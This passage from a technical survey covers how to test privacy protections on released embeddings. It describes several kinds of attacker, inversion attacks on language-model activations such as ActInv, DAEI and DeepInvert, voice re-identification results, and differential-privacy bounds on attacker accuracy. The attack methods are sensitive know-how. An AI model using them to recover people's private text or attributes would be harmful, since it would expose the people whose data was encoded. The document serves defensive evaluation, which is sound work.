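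Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Adversarial Representation Learning for Effective and Efficient Image Obfuscation*, trained encoders to separate pictures of living things from pictures of objects, then trained attackers to identify which of ten classes each picture showed. Adding noise to the encoded representation, both during and after training, cut the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 19.8%. An attacker that knew only whether a picture showed one of the six animals or one of the four vehicles would score 20%, so this attacker learned almost nothing beyond the permitted task. However, the adversary used during training at this point in the network was a single layer. If the later attacker had the same design, it was a linear probe, and a deeper attacker might have recovered more. The result one block earlier is more reassuring, because accuracy fell from 69.3% to 21.7% there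 and the matching design is deeper.

### Nonlinear attackers have gaps too

A multilayer network with enough hidden units can represent almost any pattern, but training may not find it. Suppose the exclusive-or is extended to twenty coordinates, so that age depends on whether the number of negative signs is odd or even. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the Bayes-optimal attacker would still be right about 70% of the time. An ordinary network would probably stay near 50%, because no smaller group of coordinates provides a partial signal for training to build on. Such a pattern is unlikely to arise by accident, though training an encoder to defeat networks somewhat favors patterns that are hard for networks to learn.

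A *nearest-neighbour* attacker doesn't have this training problem. It finds the labelled vectors closest to the target and predicts their most common age group. It solves the two-coordinate exclusive-or easily and is good at recognising people whose other vectors it already has. It does badly when the leak occupies a small part of a long vector. If the exclusive-or sits in 2 coordinates out of 768 and the rest vary independently with variance 1, changing the sign of one relevant coordinate adds about 4 to the squared distance between two vectors. The irrelevant coordinates make that squared distance vary with a standard deviation of about 78, so the nearest neighbours are close to a random selection. A linear probe would also fail here, but a multilayer network could learn to ignore the other 766 coordinates if it had enough examples.

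*Kernel methods* replace the plain coordinates with a function that measures how similar two vectors are, which amounts to fitting a linear classifier to a larger set of features. A quadratic kernel, for instance, includes the product z₁z₂ as a feature, so it solves the exclusive-or but not the three-coordinate version, which needs a product of three coordinates. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that earlier kernel-based protections have a corresponding weakness. They remove only what a linear classifier could find among one kernel's features, so an attacker who combines those features nonlinearly may still succeed.

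Akbari and colleagues instead minimise the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which tests for dependence without training a classifier. It compares every pair of people and is large when those with similar vectors also tend to share the attribute. For n people, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

where K holds the similarities between vectors, L holds the similarities between attributes, and H subtracts the averages. For suitable kernels, the true value is zero only if the vector and attribute are independent. An estimate from a finite sample is less conclusive. The method looks for smooth relationships, since with no such restriction it could find complicated patterns in pure chance. A leak in which age alternates over very short distances could therefore pass unnoticed unless the kernel is narrow and the sample is large.

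An attacker can also add a *denoising stage*, a network that tries to restore the original code before reconstruction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this on images in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*. Their attacker trained an unprotected imitation of the encoder and used it to produce clean codes for its own pictures. It then trained one network to turn protected codes into clean ones and another to turn the restored codes into pictures. On noised codes from an early layer of a face-image model, adding the denoising stage reduced the average squared error of the reconstructions from 0.172 to 0.090, compared with 0.010 for an attack on unprotected codes. At a late layer, the error fell only from 0.231 to 0.229.

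Denoising can't create information, so a single network working directly from the noised vector could in principle do as well as an attacker with a separate denoising stage, provided both are trained on noised data. The extra stage helps because the clean codes are a more detailed training target than the final answer. It can also hurt, because a denoiser that minimises squared error concentrates on the directions in which codes vary most and may smooth away a small variation that reveals age.

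### Searching for the input

Some attacks use optimization instead of a trained classifier. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed ActInv, an attack on split language models, where the user's device runs the first few blocks and sends the resulting activations to a server. The server has the weights of those blocks. It starts with random token embeddings, runs them through the same blocks and compares the output with the activations it received. It adjusts the embeddings up to 2,000 times to reduce the difference, then replaces each with the nearest real token.

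On Qwen3-8B, with the first five blocks on the device, ActInv scored 99.5 for token recovery (the average of precision and recall, in percent), while an attack that trained a model to predict tokens from activations scored 43.1. When the device set half of the activations to zero, ActInv scored 96.6 and the trained attack scored 18.6. An evaluator who had tried only the trained attack would have badly underestimated the leak. The trained attack was faster, taking 0.22 minutes per prompt (not counting training) compared with 7.2 for ActInv, but someone who wants to read a particular message can easily wait seven minutes.

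Gaussian noise gave little protection until it was very strong. At the second-highest of five noise levels, 94.5% of the tokens that ActInv recovered from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B were correct. At the highest level, only 3.6% were correct, but the server's answers were also useless. On Falcon3-1B, another small model, 78.7% were still correct at the highest level, so the same nominal noise can protect one encoder but not another.

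ActInv needs the encoder's weights, and it can miss an attribute even when it has them. It searches for the single input that best matches the vector, but the best guess about age depends on every input that could have produced it. Suppose a released vector came from one of three reviews, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first review's author is over 45, and the other two authors are under 35. Guessing from the most likely review gives "over 45", but "under 35" is right 60% of the time. Strong noise leaves many possible inputs, so a classifier trained directly on age may predict it correctly even when ActInv recovers only nonsense.

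### Choosing the attackers and deciding when to stop

These attackers miss different leakage, so a sensible minimum set is a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour attacker, a kernel method and a network with one or two hidden layers. If the designers trained the encoder against an adversary, the set should also include a new attacker with at least that adversary's capacity. If the eavesdropper can extract the encoder's weights from the app, the evaluator should add a search such as ActInv, followed by a classifier that predicts age from the recovered text.

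Software can automate part of choosing the attacker's architecture. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (2024) uses AutoGluon and TabPFN. AutoGluon tries many kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks. TabPFN is a pretrained network that predicts from a table of labelled examples. The version used in that paper accepts at most 100 features, so longer vectors have to be shortened first, which may discard the leaked information.

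The evaluator should report the result of the strongest attacker, as Öztürk and colleagues do with their four families, but should choose that attacker on the tuning set, because the best of several test scores can be high by chance. If 20 independent attackers guess at random on 1,000 balanced test records, the best will score about 53% on average. Which attacker is strongest may also depend on what the eavesdropper knows. In *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026), giving attackers the wrong embedding model weakened two older kinds of sequence network more than it weakened a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

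The evaluator can decide when to stop adding capacity by doubling the width of the network, then adding a layer, and watching the loss on the training and tuning sets. If both losses are still falling, the attacker needs more capacity or longer training. If the training loss is near zero while the tuning loss rises, more capacity is unlikely to help, and the evaluator should collect more labelled vectors or restrict the network more tightly. It is reasonable to stop when two successive doublings of capacity, and one doubling of the labelled data, each improve the tuning score by less than the smallest leak that would matter, say one percentage point.

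The plateau still needs a check, because every attacker in the set may be missing the same kind of pattern. The evaluator can assign each reviewer a random label and slightly shift two coordinates of that reviewer's code, with the same sign for one label and opposite signs for the other. After adding the usual noise, the evaluator trains all the attackers to predict the label, along with an extra network that receives only those two coordinates. The extra network's accuracy shows roughly how much of the planted leak is recoverable. If the extra network succeeds and the others don't, the plateau may reflect the attackers' limits, and their failure to predict age should count as inconclusive.

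## How much does it matter what the attacker knows and is trained on?

Two attackers with the same architecture can get very different results from the same released vectors, depending on what they know about the system and what they trained on. The evaluator has to settle five things before training anything:

| Decision | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Has only a similar model | Can query the real one or read its weights |
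| Noise | Doesn't know there is any | Knows its distribution |
| Training vectors | Clean | Noised in the same way as the target's |
| People | Reviewers from another site or country | Reviewers like the target |
| Labels | A few dozen known ages | Tens of thousands |

Anyone with a copy of the review app can have the stronger version of the first three rows. The stronger version of the last two depends on finding enough suitable people whose age is known. Even the stronger attacker doesn't know the noise values drawn for the target's vector. If it did, it could subtract them and recover the code exactly.

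### Clean or noised training vectors

An attacker trained on clean vectors learns to rely on the features that best separate the groups before noise is added. Suppose two coordinates of the code differ between two age groups of equal size. The narrow coordinate averages +0.1 for older reviewers and −0.1 for younger ones, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. The wide coordinate averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear attacker on clean vectors gives the narrow coordinate 250 times the weight of the wide one and is almost never wrong.

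If we now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 to both coordinates, it obscures the narrow coordinate's gap of 0.2 but leaves much of the wide coordinate's gap of 2 detectable. The clean-trained attacker keeps its old weights and is right 58% of the time. An attacker of the same kind trained on noised vectors relies mainly on the wide coordinate and is right 82% of the time. An evaluator who ran only the clean-trained attacker would conclude that the noise had removed nearly all of the leak.

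Some published evaluations have tested protections against attackers that were not trained on protected embeddings. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments with Vec2Text, an attack that reconstructs a text from its embedding. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate largely defeated the attack while preserving the embeddings' usefulness for search, but they used the attack developers' pretrained inversion models without retraining them on noised vectors. Rounding each coordinate to 8 bits cut the reconstruction score on one dataset from 59.1 to 19.0 out of 100, again without retraining the attacker. Both results are weak evidence of how well the protections would work against an attacker trained on protected embeddings.

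### Reconstructing text through noise

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested a prepared attacker on the same kind of noise. In their attack, DAEI (denoising-aware embedding inversion), the attacker can query the noisy embedding service but has no access to the encoder's weights or to any clean vector. The attack also requires the noise's standard deviation, which the attacker can estimate by submitting one text repeatedly and measuring how much the returned embeddings vary. With a 768-coordinate embedding, ten queries are enough to estimate it to within about 1%.

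The table gives results for two text-embedding models, GTR-base and GTE-base, with noise of 0.01 per coordinate. The score is BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences the reconstruction shares with the original.

| Attacker | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean vectors | 0.135 | 0.085 |
| Trained on noised vectors | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| Trained on vectors from a separate denoiser | 0.362 | 0.269 |
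| DAEI, with denoiser and text generator trained together | 0.488 | 0.315 |
| Clean-trained attacker on vectors without noise | 0.625 | 0.439 |

On GTR-base, the noise appears to remove almost four-fifths of the reconstruction score when measured with the clean-trained attacker, but DAEI shows that an attacker can keep 78% of it. The released vectors are equally informative in both cases, so the difference comes from the attacker.

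Training on noised vectors helped surprisingly little by itself, and Wang and colleagues blame the way Vec2Text refines its guesses. After producing a first draft, the attack embeds the draft, compares the result with the target vector and uses the difference to decide what to change. If z is the target's clean code and f(x̂) is the draft's, the attack observes

(z + N₁) − (f(x̂) + N₂) = (z − f(x̂)) + (N₁ − N₂)

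where N₁ and N₂ are independent draws of noise. The first bracket on the right is the useful correction. The second has twice the variance of a single draw, so its typical length is √2 × 0.01 × √768, or about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for one draw. As the draft improves, the useful part shrinks and the noise does not, so the attack increasingly chases noise. DAEI passes both vectors through a denoiser before comparing them.

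Training that denoiser is difficult because the usual method needs clean targets. Write h for the denoiser, Y for the noised vector, d for the number of coordinates and σ for the noise's standard deviation. *Stein's unbiased risk estimate* gives the denoiser's expected error without using the clean vector:

E‖h(Y) − z‖² = E[‖h(Y) − Y‖² + 2σ² div h(Y)] − dσ²

The divergence, div h, sums how strongly each output coordinate responds to a small change in the same input coordinate. The first term on the right shrinks as the denoiser's output gets closer to its input, so minimising that term alone would leave the input unchanged. The divergence term adds a penalty when the denoiser follows every small movement of its input, since much of that movement is noise.

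Suppose, for example, that the clean values of one coordinate have mean zero and variance 4, the noise has variance 1, and the denoiser multiplies its input by a constant a. The attacker sees only the noised values, which have variance 5, and the formula gives an estimated error of 5(1 − a)² + 2a − 1. This is 1, the noise variance, if the denoiser leaves its input unchanged (a = 1), and 4, the variance of the clean values, if it always outputs zero (a = 0). The lowest error is 0.8, at a = 0.8, which is the same result an attacker with clean targets would have found.

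DAEI replaces the constant with a neural network, which reduced the mean squared error of the noised GTR vectors by 29%. Training the network further together with the text generator made it slightly worse at denoising but improved the reconstructions, because the network learned to preserve the directions that the generator uses.

The attacker does not need to know the noise level exactly. An attack trained for noise of 0.01 still scored 0.463 on GTR-base when the noise was 0.015, and 0.397 when it was 0.02. Varying the noise slightly from one release to the next would therefore add little protection.

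Even DAEI may understate what an attacker can do. The attacker receives the hidden text's noised code only once, so it can't average away that noise, but it can query its own texts as often as it likes. By averaging 100 answers for each of its texts, it could get nearly clean targets for training an ordinary denoiser. Doing the same for each draft in the correction step would remove almost all of N₂. In the running case the encoder is on the phone, so an attacker who extracts it can compute clean codes of its own texts without any averaging.

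These experiments measure reconstruction rather than attribute inference, so the scores don't measure how well an attacker could guess a writer's age. The general lesson still applies to attribute inference, because both attacks learn a rule from training vectors and apply it to noised ones, as in the example with narrow and wide coordinates. But a denoiser may not help in the same way, because an age classifier has no correction step to double the noise. It therefore makes sense to train one classifier directly on noised vectors and another on denoised ones.

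### Voices and the people who try to recognise them

Research on disguising voices compares attackers with different levels of knowledge most clearly. Since 2020, the VoicePrivacy Challenges have asked teams to build *anonymisers*, which alter a recording so that the words remain but the voice seems to belong to someone else. An attacker with other recordings of known speakers then tries to identify who is talking. The attacker is identifying a person rather than an attribute, and most of the anonymisers resynthesise the voice instead of simply adding noise, but the evaluator faces the same choices about what the attacker knows and is trained on.

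The main score is the *equal error rate* (EER). The attacker gives each pair of recordings a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the rate of false matches between different speakers equals the rate of missed matches for the same speaker. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) explains that 0% means the attacker can identify every speaker and 50% means it is guessing, so a higher EER is better for privacy.

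Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*, compared three attackers:

- An *ignorant* attacker doesn't know that anyone has altered the recording. It compares the disguised voice with ordinary recordings, using a recogniser trained on ordinary speech.
- A *lazy-informed* attacker has the anonymiser and runs its own recordings of each speaker through it before comparing. The recogniser is still trained on ordinary speech.
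- A *semi-informed* attacker also runs the recogniser's training data through the anonymiser and retrains the recogniser on the result.

The EER was 3.3% without any protection. With protection, it depended on the attacker, even though the protected recordings stayed the same. Several anonymisers exceeded 50% against ignorant attackers, which looks like perfect privacy, but the highest average EER against lazy-informed attackers was 37.8%. The organisers also tried semi-informed attackers on six of the systems. The EER fell substantially further for all six, though it stayed above the unprotected level.

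One anonymiser, called K2, fell from above 50% against ignorant attackers to 3.75% against lazy-informed ones, almost the same as no protection. Its disguised voices sounded very unlike the originals, which caused errors in a recogniser built for ordinary speech. But the voices were still easy to tell apart, so an attacker who disguised its own recordings in the same way could match them. The ranking of the other systems also changed. Five anonymisers beat the organisers' main baseline system against ignorant attackers, and four different ones beat it against lazy-informed attackers. Testing against a weak attacker can therefore exaggerate how good a protection is and lead a designer to choose the wrong one.

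Even the semi-informed attacker doesn't know which artificial voice the anonymiser picked for a particular recording. Tomashenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers had recordings disguised with the same artificial voices as the targets, and identified speakers as well as if there had been no disguise. Having such recordings corresponds to knowing the noise values in the running case.

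The organisers used only the semi-informed attacker in 2022 and 2024, and *Listen to the Features* (2026) reports that the 2026 rules assume the same attacker. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that six systems submitted in 2024 reached an EER of at least 40% against this attacker, compared with 4.6% for unprotected speech. The system with the highest EER, 49.5%, transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read out the transcript, but it lost most of the speaker's emotion.

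The organisers then held a contest for attackers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gave teams the original and disguised training recordings, a description of each anonymiser and, where available, its software. Eleven teams attacked seven anonymisers, including four that had scored above 40%. The best attackers' EERs were 7 to 18 percentage points lower than the standard semi-informed attacker's. Most winning entries took a recogniser already trained on a large amount of ordinary speech and adapted it to the disguised recordings. The organisers concluded that the 2024 results had overestimated privacy, although the best anonymisers still kept the EER above 25%.

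The standard attacker and the winners had similar knowledge of the anonymisers, so the second drop came from better models and better use of training data.

### Training on different people

An eavesdropper may have to train on reviewers who differ from the target. Wang and colleagues tested a similar mismatch for text by running DAEI on kinds of writing it had not trained on. On medical exam questions it scored 0.487, almost the same as on familiar text, while the attacker trained on noised vectors without a denoiser scored 0.174. On news articles, which were longer, DAEI scored only 0.079, but the score without noise was only 0.102, so the low result was due mostly to the type of text.

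An older experiment tested a different kind of mismatch, between the attacker's data and the defender's. In *AttriGuard*, Jia and Gong (2018) tried to stop an attacker from using people's app ratings to infer which of 25 cities they had lived in. They trained their own classifier to predict the city, then changed a few ratings so that it would predict a different one. They expected the changes to fool the attacker's classifier too, because both classifiers would have learned similar patterns.

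A neural network guessed people's cities correctly from their unprotected ratings 39% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city. After the defence changed about four ratings per person, the same kind of network was right about 10% of the time if it had trained on the same people as the defender's classifier, and just under 15% if it had trained on entirely different people. Different training data helped the attacker here because the defence had tuned its changes to the defender's classifier. An evaluator who reuses the defender's training set could therefore miss part of the leak.

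Both groups came from the same population, so the experiment doesn't test an attacker whose group differs systematically from the other. Jia and Gong also randomly chose which users would disclose their cities and serve as training data. Real users who publish such facts may differ from those who don't, which could make an attack less accurate against users who keep them private.

Their results probably also understate the leak because the average user had rated 23 apps, so changing about four entries left most of the information in place. The fall in accuracy to that of the baseline guess suggests that the changes misled these classifiers, not that the ratings no longer revealed the city. Jia and Gong did try a network trained on ratings altered by AttriGuard, and it did no better than the ordinary one. That is some evidence for the defence, but a single network may have failed to learn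 the pattern.

The idea of fooling the attacker's model has since been applied to voices. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) adds small, carefully chosen changes to disguised speech and often reaches an EER of 50%. The improvement persists when the attacker knows about the changes and tries to remove them. Retraining a recogniser on altered speech is a different attack from cleaning the speech, and this kind of protection should be tested against both.

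### When the attacker has only a substitute for the encoder

Some systems keep part of the encoding process secret. A client might secretly reorder the vocabulary before sending vectors to a language model in the cloud. The attacker then can't generate training pairs with the real system and has to build a *surrogate*, an imitation that it runs on public text. Differences between the surrogate and the real system make the attacker less accurate, so an evaluator who tests only this attacker may overestimate how much the secrecy protects privacy.

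*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) shows how an attacker can reduce this handicap. The attacker is a server that knows the language model's architecture but not the client's secrets. It trains surrogates on other text and imitates the client's protection to obtain vectors whose tokens it knows. It also learns from a large supply of the real client's vectors, whose tokens it doesn't know.

The attack uses unlabelled client vectors to adapt its model to the real system. A slowly updated copy of the model predicts the most likely tokens for a client vector, and the model is trained to give similar predictions when part of the input is masked. The attack alternates this with ordinary training on the surrogate's labelled vectors, from which the model learns to match vectors to tokens.

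DeepInvert recovered 73.5% of the tokens in film reviews protected by ObfusLM, which combines a secret vocabulary order with mixing of token vectors. An earlier attack that trained only on labelled vectors recovered 26.2%. On medical questions sent to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, DeepInvert recovered 80.4% and the earlier attack 45.7%. But on simpler tasks such as classifying whole sentences, some protections based on differential privacy limited what DeepInvert recovered while remaining useful.

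An eavesdropper who wants to infer age could try the same method, since intercepting a thousand unlabelled vectors is easier than learning a thousand people's ages. It may work less well for age than for words, because uses of the same word tend to produce similar vectors, while people of the same age may write very differently.

### How many labels?

In a reconstruction attack, the labels are the submitted texts themselves, which the attacker already knows. This is why DAEI could train on up to 7 million texts. An age classifier needs texts by people whose ages are known, and running one person's review through the app a thousand times still provides data from only one person.

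A simple attacker shows how much this can matter. It averages the labelled vectors in each of two equal age groups and assigns the target to the nearer average. Suppose the vector has d = 768 coordinates, each varying independently within a group with a standard deviation of 1. If the true group averages are a distance 2r apart and the attacker has n labels, its accuracy is approximately

Φ(r² / √(r² + d/n))

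where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term d/n comes from errors in the estimated averages. The table compares a large leak (averages 2 apart) with a small one (averages 0.5 apart).

| Labelled people | Large leak | Small leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.3% | 50.9% |
| 1,000 | 77.4% | 52.7% |
| 10,000 | 83.2% | 56.6% |
| 100,000 | 84.0% | 59.3% |
| No limit | 84.1% | 59.9% |

An attacker trained with a thousand labels gets most of the available advantage over guessing when the leak is large, but only about a quarter of it when the leak is small. Training on many noisy copies of each review would reduce the errors caused by noise, but not the errors caused by having seen only a thousand people.

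An evaluator can test whether a shortage of labels is limiting the attacker by training it on a quarter, a half and then all of the labelled people, and plotting its accuracy on the tuning set against the number of people. The curve also shows roughly how many labels an eavesdropper would need to become a threat.

### Is a well-informed attacker realistic?

A real eavesdropper may lack the encoder, the noise distribution or thousands of labelled vectors from the right population, so a test that gives the attacker all three doesn't predict what a casual thief would learn. But most of this knowledge is easier to get than it sounds. DAEI needed only access to the service and a few queries to measure the noise, and DeepInvert did well without the client's secrets. In the running case, every user has the encoder on their phone.

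The encoder's secrecy can also fail after the vectors are released. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* describes an earlier scheme that used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore its input, as a kind of cipher. Anyone who discovered its parameters could decode the messages. A thief who copies the site's vectors today can keep them until the encoder leaks, and the site can't add more noise to the stolen copies. The noise values are easier to keep secret, because the phone draws new ones for each release and can discard them immediately.

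The designer's objection is a good reason to test several attackers with different knowledge, as the 2020 VoicePrivacy organisers did. If an attacker guesses age correctly 55% of the time without the encoder and 75% with it, the protection depends heavily on keeping the encoder secret. The designer can then decide whether to rely on it staying secret.

Extra knowledge can't hurt an ideal attacker, who could ignore it, but a trained attacker may do worse with it. In the AttriGuard experiments, when the defence changed more than three ratings per person on average, a random forest trained without information about the defence did at least as well as every attacker adapted to it. Evaluators should therefore test less informed attackers too.

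## What does differential privacy promise about an attacker's accuracy?

A better attacker might succeed where a trained one fails, but local differential privacy limits every attacker because it constrains the released vectors themselves. Under its strict form (δ = 0), replacing one review with any other changes the probability of any set of released vectors by a factor of at most e^ε. These probabilities come only from the noise, so the guarantee doesn't depend on who the reviewers are or what the attacker knows about them.

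### Choosing the noise

The *Laplace mechanism* adds independent noise to each coordinate, with density proportional to exp(−|n|/b). Replacing one code with another changes the density at any vector by a factor of at most exp(D₁/b), where D₁ is the L1 distance between the codes, the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. The designer therefore sets b to the greatest such distance, the L1 sensitivity, divided by ε. Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, rescale each code so that the absolute values of its coordinates add up to 1. No two such codes are more than 2 apart, so b = 2/ε is enough. (Several published guarantees turned out to be much weaker than claimed because of mistakes at this step.)

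The *Gaussian mechanism* adds normally distributed noise and uses the L2 sensitivity, the greatest straight-line distance between codes. L2 sensitivity suits long vectors better than L1 sensitivity. For example, two codes with 16 coordinates and an L2 length of 1 are at most 2 apart in L2 distance but can be 8 apart in L1 distance.

Gaussian noise can't satisfy the strict definition. The ratio of the two densities keeps growing as the released vector moves further out along the line through the two codes, so no finite ε covers every vector. According to *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024), this is why researchers introduced δ, which allows for the rare vectors where the ratio exceeds e^ε.

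### From ε to accuracy

Imagine that the phone ignores the real review and always sends a noised version of the same fixed review. The attacker's answer would then have nothing to do with the real reviewer, so it could be right no more often than the baseline guess. If the phone goes back to sending the real review, the definition allows the probability of any answer, including the correct one, to rise by a factor of at most e^ε. Averaging over reviewers gives

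accuracy ≤ e^ε · max P(S = s)

When δ is above zero, we add δ to the right-hand side. The argument doesn't depend on any property of age, so the limit holds for any attribute. It also holds for an eavesdropper with background knowledge, if we replace the majority share with the accuracy the eavesdropper could reach from that knowledge without the vector. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, in which e^ε limits how much any attacker's expected gain can grow, whatever the attacker's prior beliefs and goal. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result for reconstructing a database record.

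This limit is most useful for attributes with many values. If the most common of 25 cities accounts for 10% of people, ε = 1 keeps the attacker's accuracy below 27.2%. If 60% of people are in the same age group, the limit is above 100%, and therefore useless, once ε exceeds 0.51.

A different argument gives a better limit for two equally likely inputs. Let a be the attacker's success rate when the input is x, and b its success rate when the input is x′. The attacker wrongly answers "x" on a share 1 − b of the vectors from x′, so the definition requires a ≤ e^ε(1 − b). By the same reasoning, b ≤ e^ε(1 − a). Adding the two inequalities and solving for the average gives

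accuracy = (a + b)/2 ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The same limit applies to two age groups of equal size, because an inequality that holds for every pair of reviews also holds for averages over the groups.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

An attacker can reach these limits exactly under randomised response if each person tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so nobody can prove a tighter upper limit from ε alone.

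When the groups differ in size, a small ε can rule out any gain over the baseline guess. If 60% of reviewers are under 35 and the rest are over 45, an attacker should answer "over 45" only when an older reviewer is at least 1.5 times as likely as a younger one to produce the vector. No vector meets that condition if e^ε is below 1.5 (ε below about 0.41). The vector may still leak a little, and balanced accuracy could be as high as 60%.

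With δ = 0, the promise also holds for each released vector separately. Seeing a vector can multiply the odds that its author is over 45 by at most e^ε. If 10% of reviewers are over 45 and ε = 1, the attacker can be at most 23.2% sure that a particular reviewer is over 45.

### The example channel

Suppose the encoder produces codes with 16 coordinates and shortens any code longer than 1 to length 1. The phone then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each coordinate. Two codes can point in opposite directions, so the L2 sensitivity is 2. In *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018), the exact condition for a guarantee of ε and δ, with sensitivity Δ and noise σ, is

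Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 2 and σ = 1, the left-hand side becomes Φ(1 − ε/2) − e^ε · Φ(−1 − ε/2). At ε = 10 the first term is 0.0000317 and the second is 0.0000217, which leaves 0.00001. So at δ = 10⁻⁵, a common choice, the channel has an ε of about 10.

An older textbook formula, σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, would give ε = 9.7. Balle and Wang point out that this formula is valid only for ε below 1, so here it overstates the privacy that the noise provides.

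With δ included, the limit on an attacker's accuracy for two equally likely inputs becomes (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). Here that is 99.995%, so the guarantee would allow an attacker who is wrong only once in about 22,000 tries.

### The trade-off curve

The noise protects people much better than one might guess from that figure. Suppose an attacker has to decide which of two reviews, x or x′, produced a vector. Let α be the rate at which it answers "x′" when the truth is x, and β the rate at which it answers "x" when the truth is x′. The attacker can lower β by answering "x′" more readily, but this raises α. The *trade-off curve* f(α) is the lowest β that any attacker can achieve at each α. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses the whole curve to define privacy, in place of ε and δ.

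For Gaussian noise we can work out the curve in a few steps. Only the vector's position along the line through the two codes helps the attacker, because the noise in the other 15 directions is the same for both reviews. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, this position follows a normal distribution centred on 0 for x and on μ for x′, where μ is the distance between the codes divided by σ. An attacker who answers "x′" above a threshold t has α = 1 − Φ(t) and β = Φ(t − μ). Eliminating t gives

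f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

If the two reviews are equally likely, the best threshold is halfway between their codes. Both error rates are then Φ(−μ/2), and the accuracy is Φ(μ/2). The two codes farthest apart in the example channel have μ = 2, so the best possible attacker is right Φ(1) = 84.1% of the time. The noise is typically four times as long as the code, but only its component along the line through the two codes hinders the attacker.

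No two codes are further apart than these, so 84.1% is also the limit on an attacker's accuracy for any attribute with two groups of equal size. The limit rises slightly to 84.6% with the 60–40 split of the running case.

The 99.995% limit is so much higher because it has to cover every system with the same ε and δ. One such system is randomised response in which people tell the truth 99.995% of the time. The Gaussian channel also satisfies many other pairs of ε and δ, each of which gives its own valid limit:

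| ε | δ | Highest accuracy the pair allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 86.8% |
| 4 | 0.085 | 98.4% |
| 8 | 0.0005 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 99.995% |

The first pair gives the exact answer, but few designers would state it as their guarantee, because a system that published the raw code 68% of the time would also satisfy it. Designers therefore keep δ tiny by convention.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in a method for training models privately. If a membership inference attack wrongly flags 10% of the people whose records were not in the training data, then under the exact curve it can correctly flag at most 61% of those whose records were. The (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow 99.95%. Gomez and colleagues warn against comparing values of ε at different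 δ, since a system with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They recommend reporting μ when it describes the curve well. For the example channel, μ = 2 describes the curve exactly.

Knowing where the codes lie can lower the limit further. Suppose every younger reviewer has the same code, every older reviewer has another, and the two codes are 0.5 apart. Then μ = 0.5, and with groups of equal size no attacker can exceed Φ(0.25) = 59.9% accuracy. Differential privacy does not guarantee this limit, because the limit depends on the codes the encoder gives real reviews. Codes also vary within real groups, so a distance of 0.5 between the group averages would not justify a limit of 59.9%. In the exclusive-or example, the attribute leaked even though the averages coincided.

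### Attributes with a lower baseline

The trade-off curve f also limits an attacker's accuracy on attributes with many values. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker's success rate is at most 1 − f(baseline), where the baseline is the accuracy of the best guess without the released data. The fixed-review argument also applies here, with the curve in place of the factor e^ε. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) derives the same limit from a more general theorem.

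Bayes security gives a second limit on an attacker's accuracy. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues define it as the best attacker's error rate divided by that of the baseline guess. They prove that this ratio is lowest for the two inputs that are easiest to tell apart, when both are equally likely. In the example channel, the minimum is 15.9% divided by 50%, or 0.317. So whatever attribute an attacker guesses, their error rate is at least 31.7% of the baseline's.

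| Baseline guess | Limit from the trade-off curve | Limit from Bayes security |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 76.4% | 71.4% |
| 1% | 37.2% | 68.6% |

Both limits are valid, so an evaluator can use whichever is lower. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is loose for attributes with two values, but it is much tighter than the other when the baseline is very low.

The choice of calculation has practical consequences. The US Census Bureau's state-level data for 2020 had ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The standard calculation would let an attacker beat the baseline by more than 99 percentage points, an intermediate method by 73, and the one based on the trade-off curve by 52. (The Bureau added noise to statistics about many people, but the same mathematics applies.)

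### Repeated release

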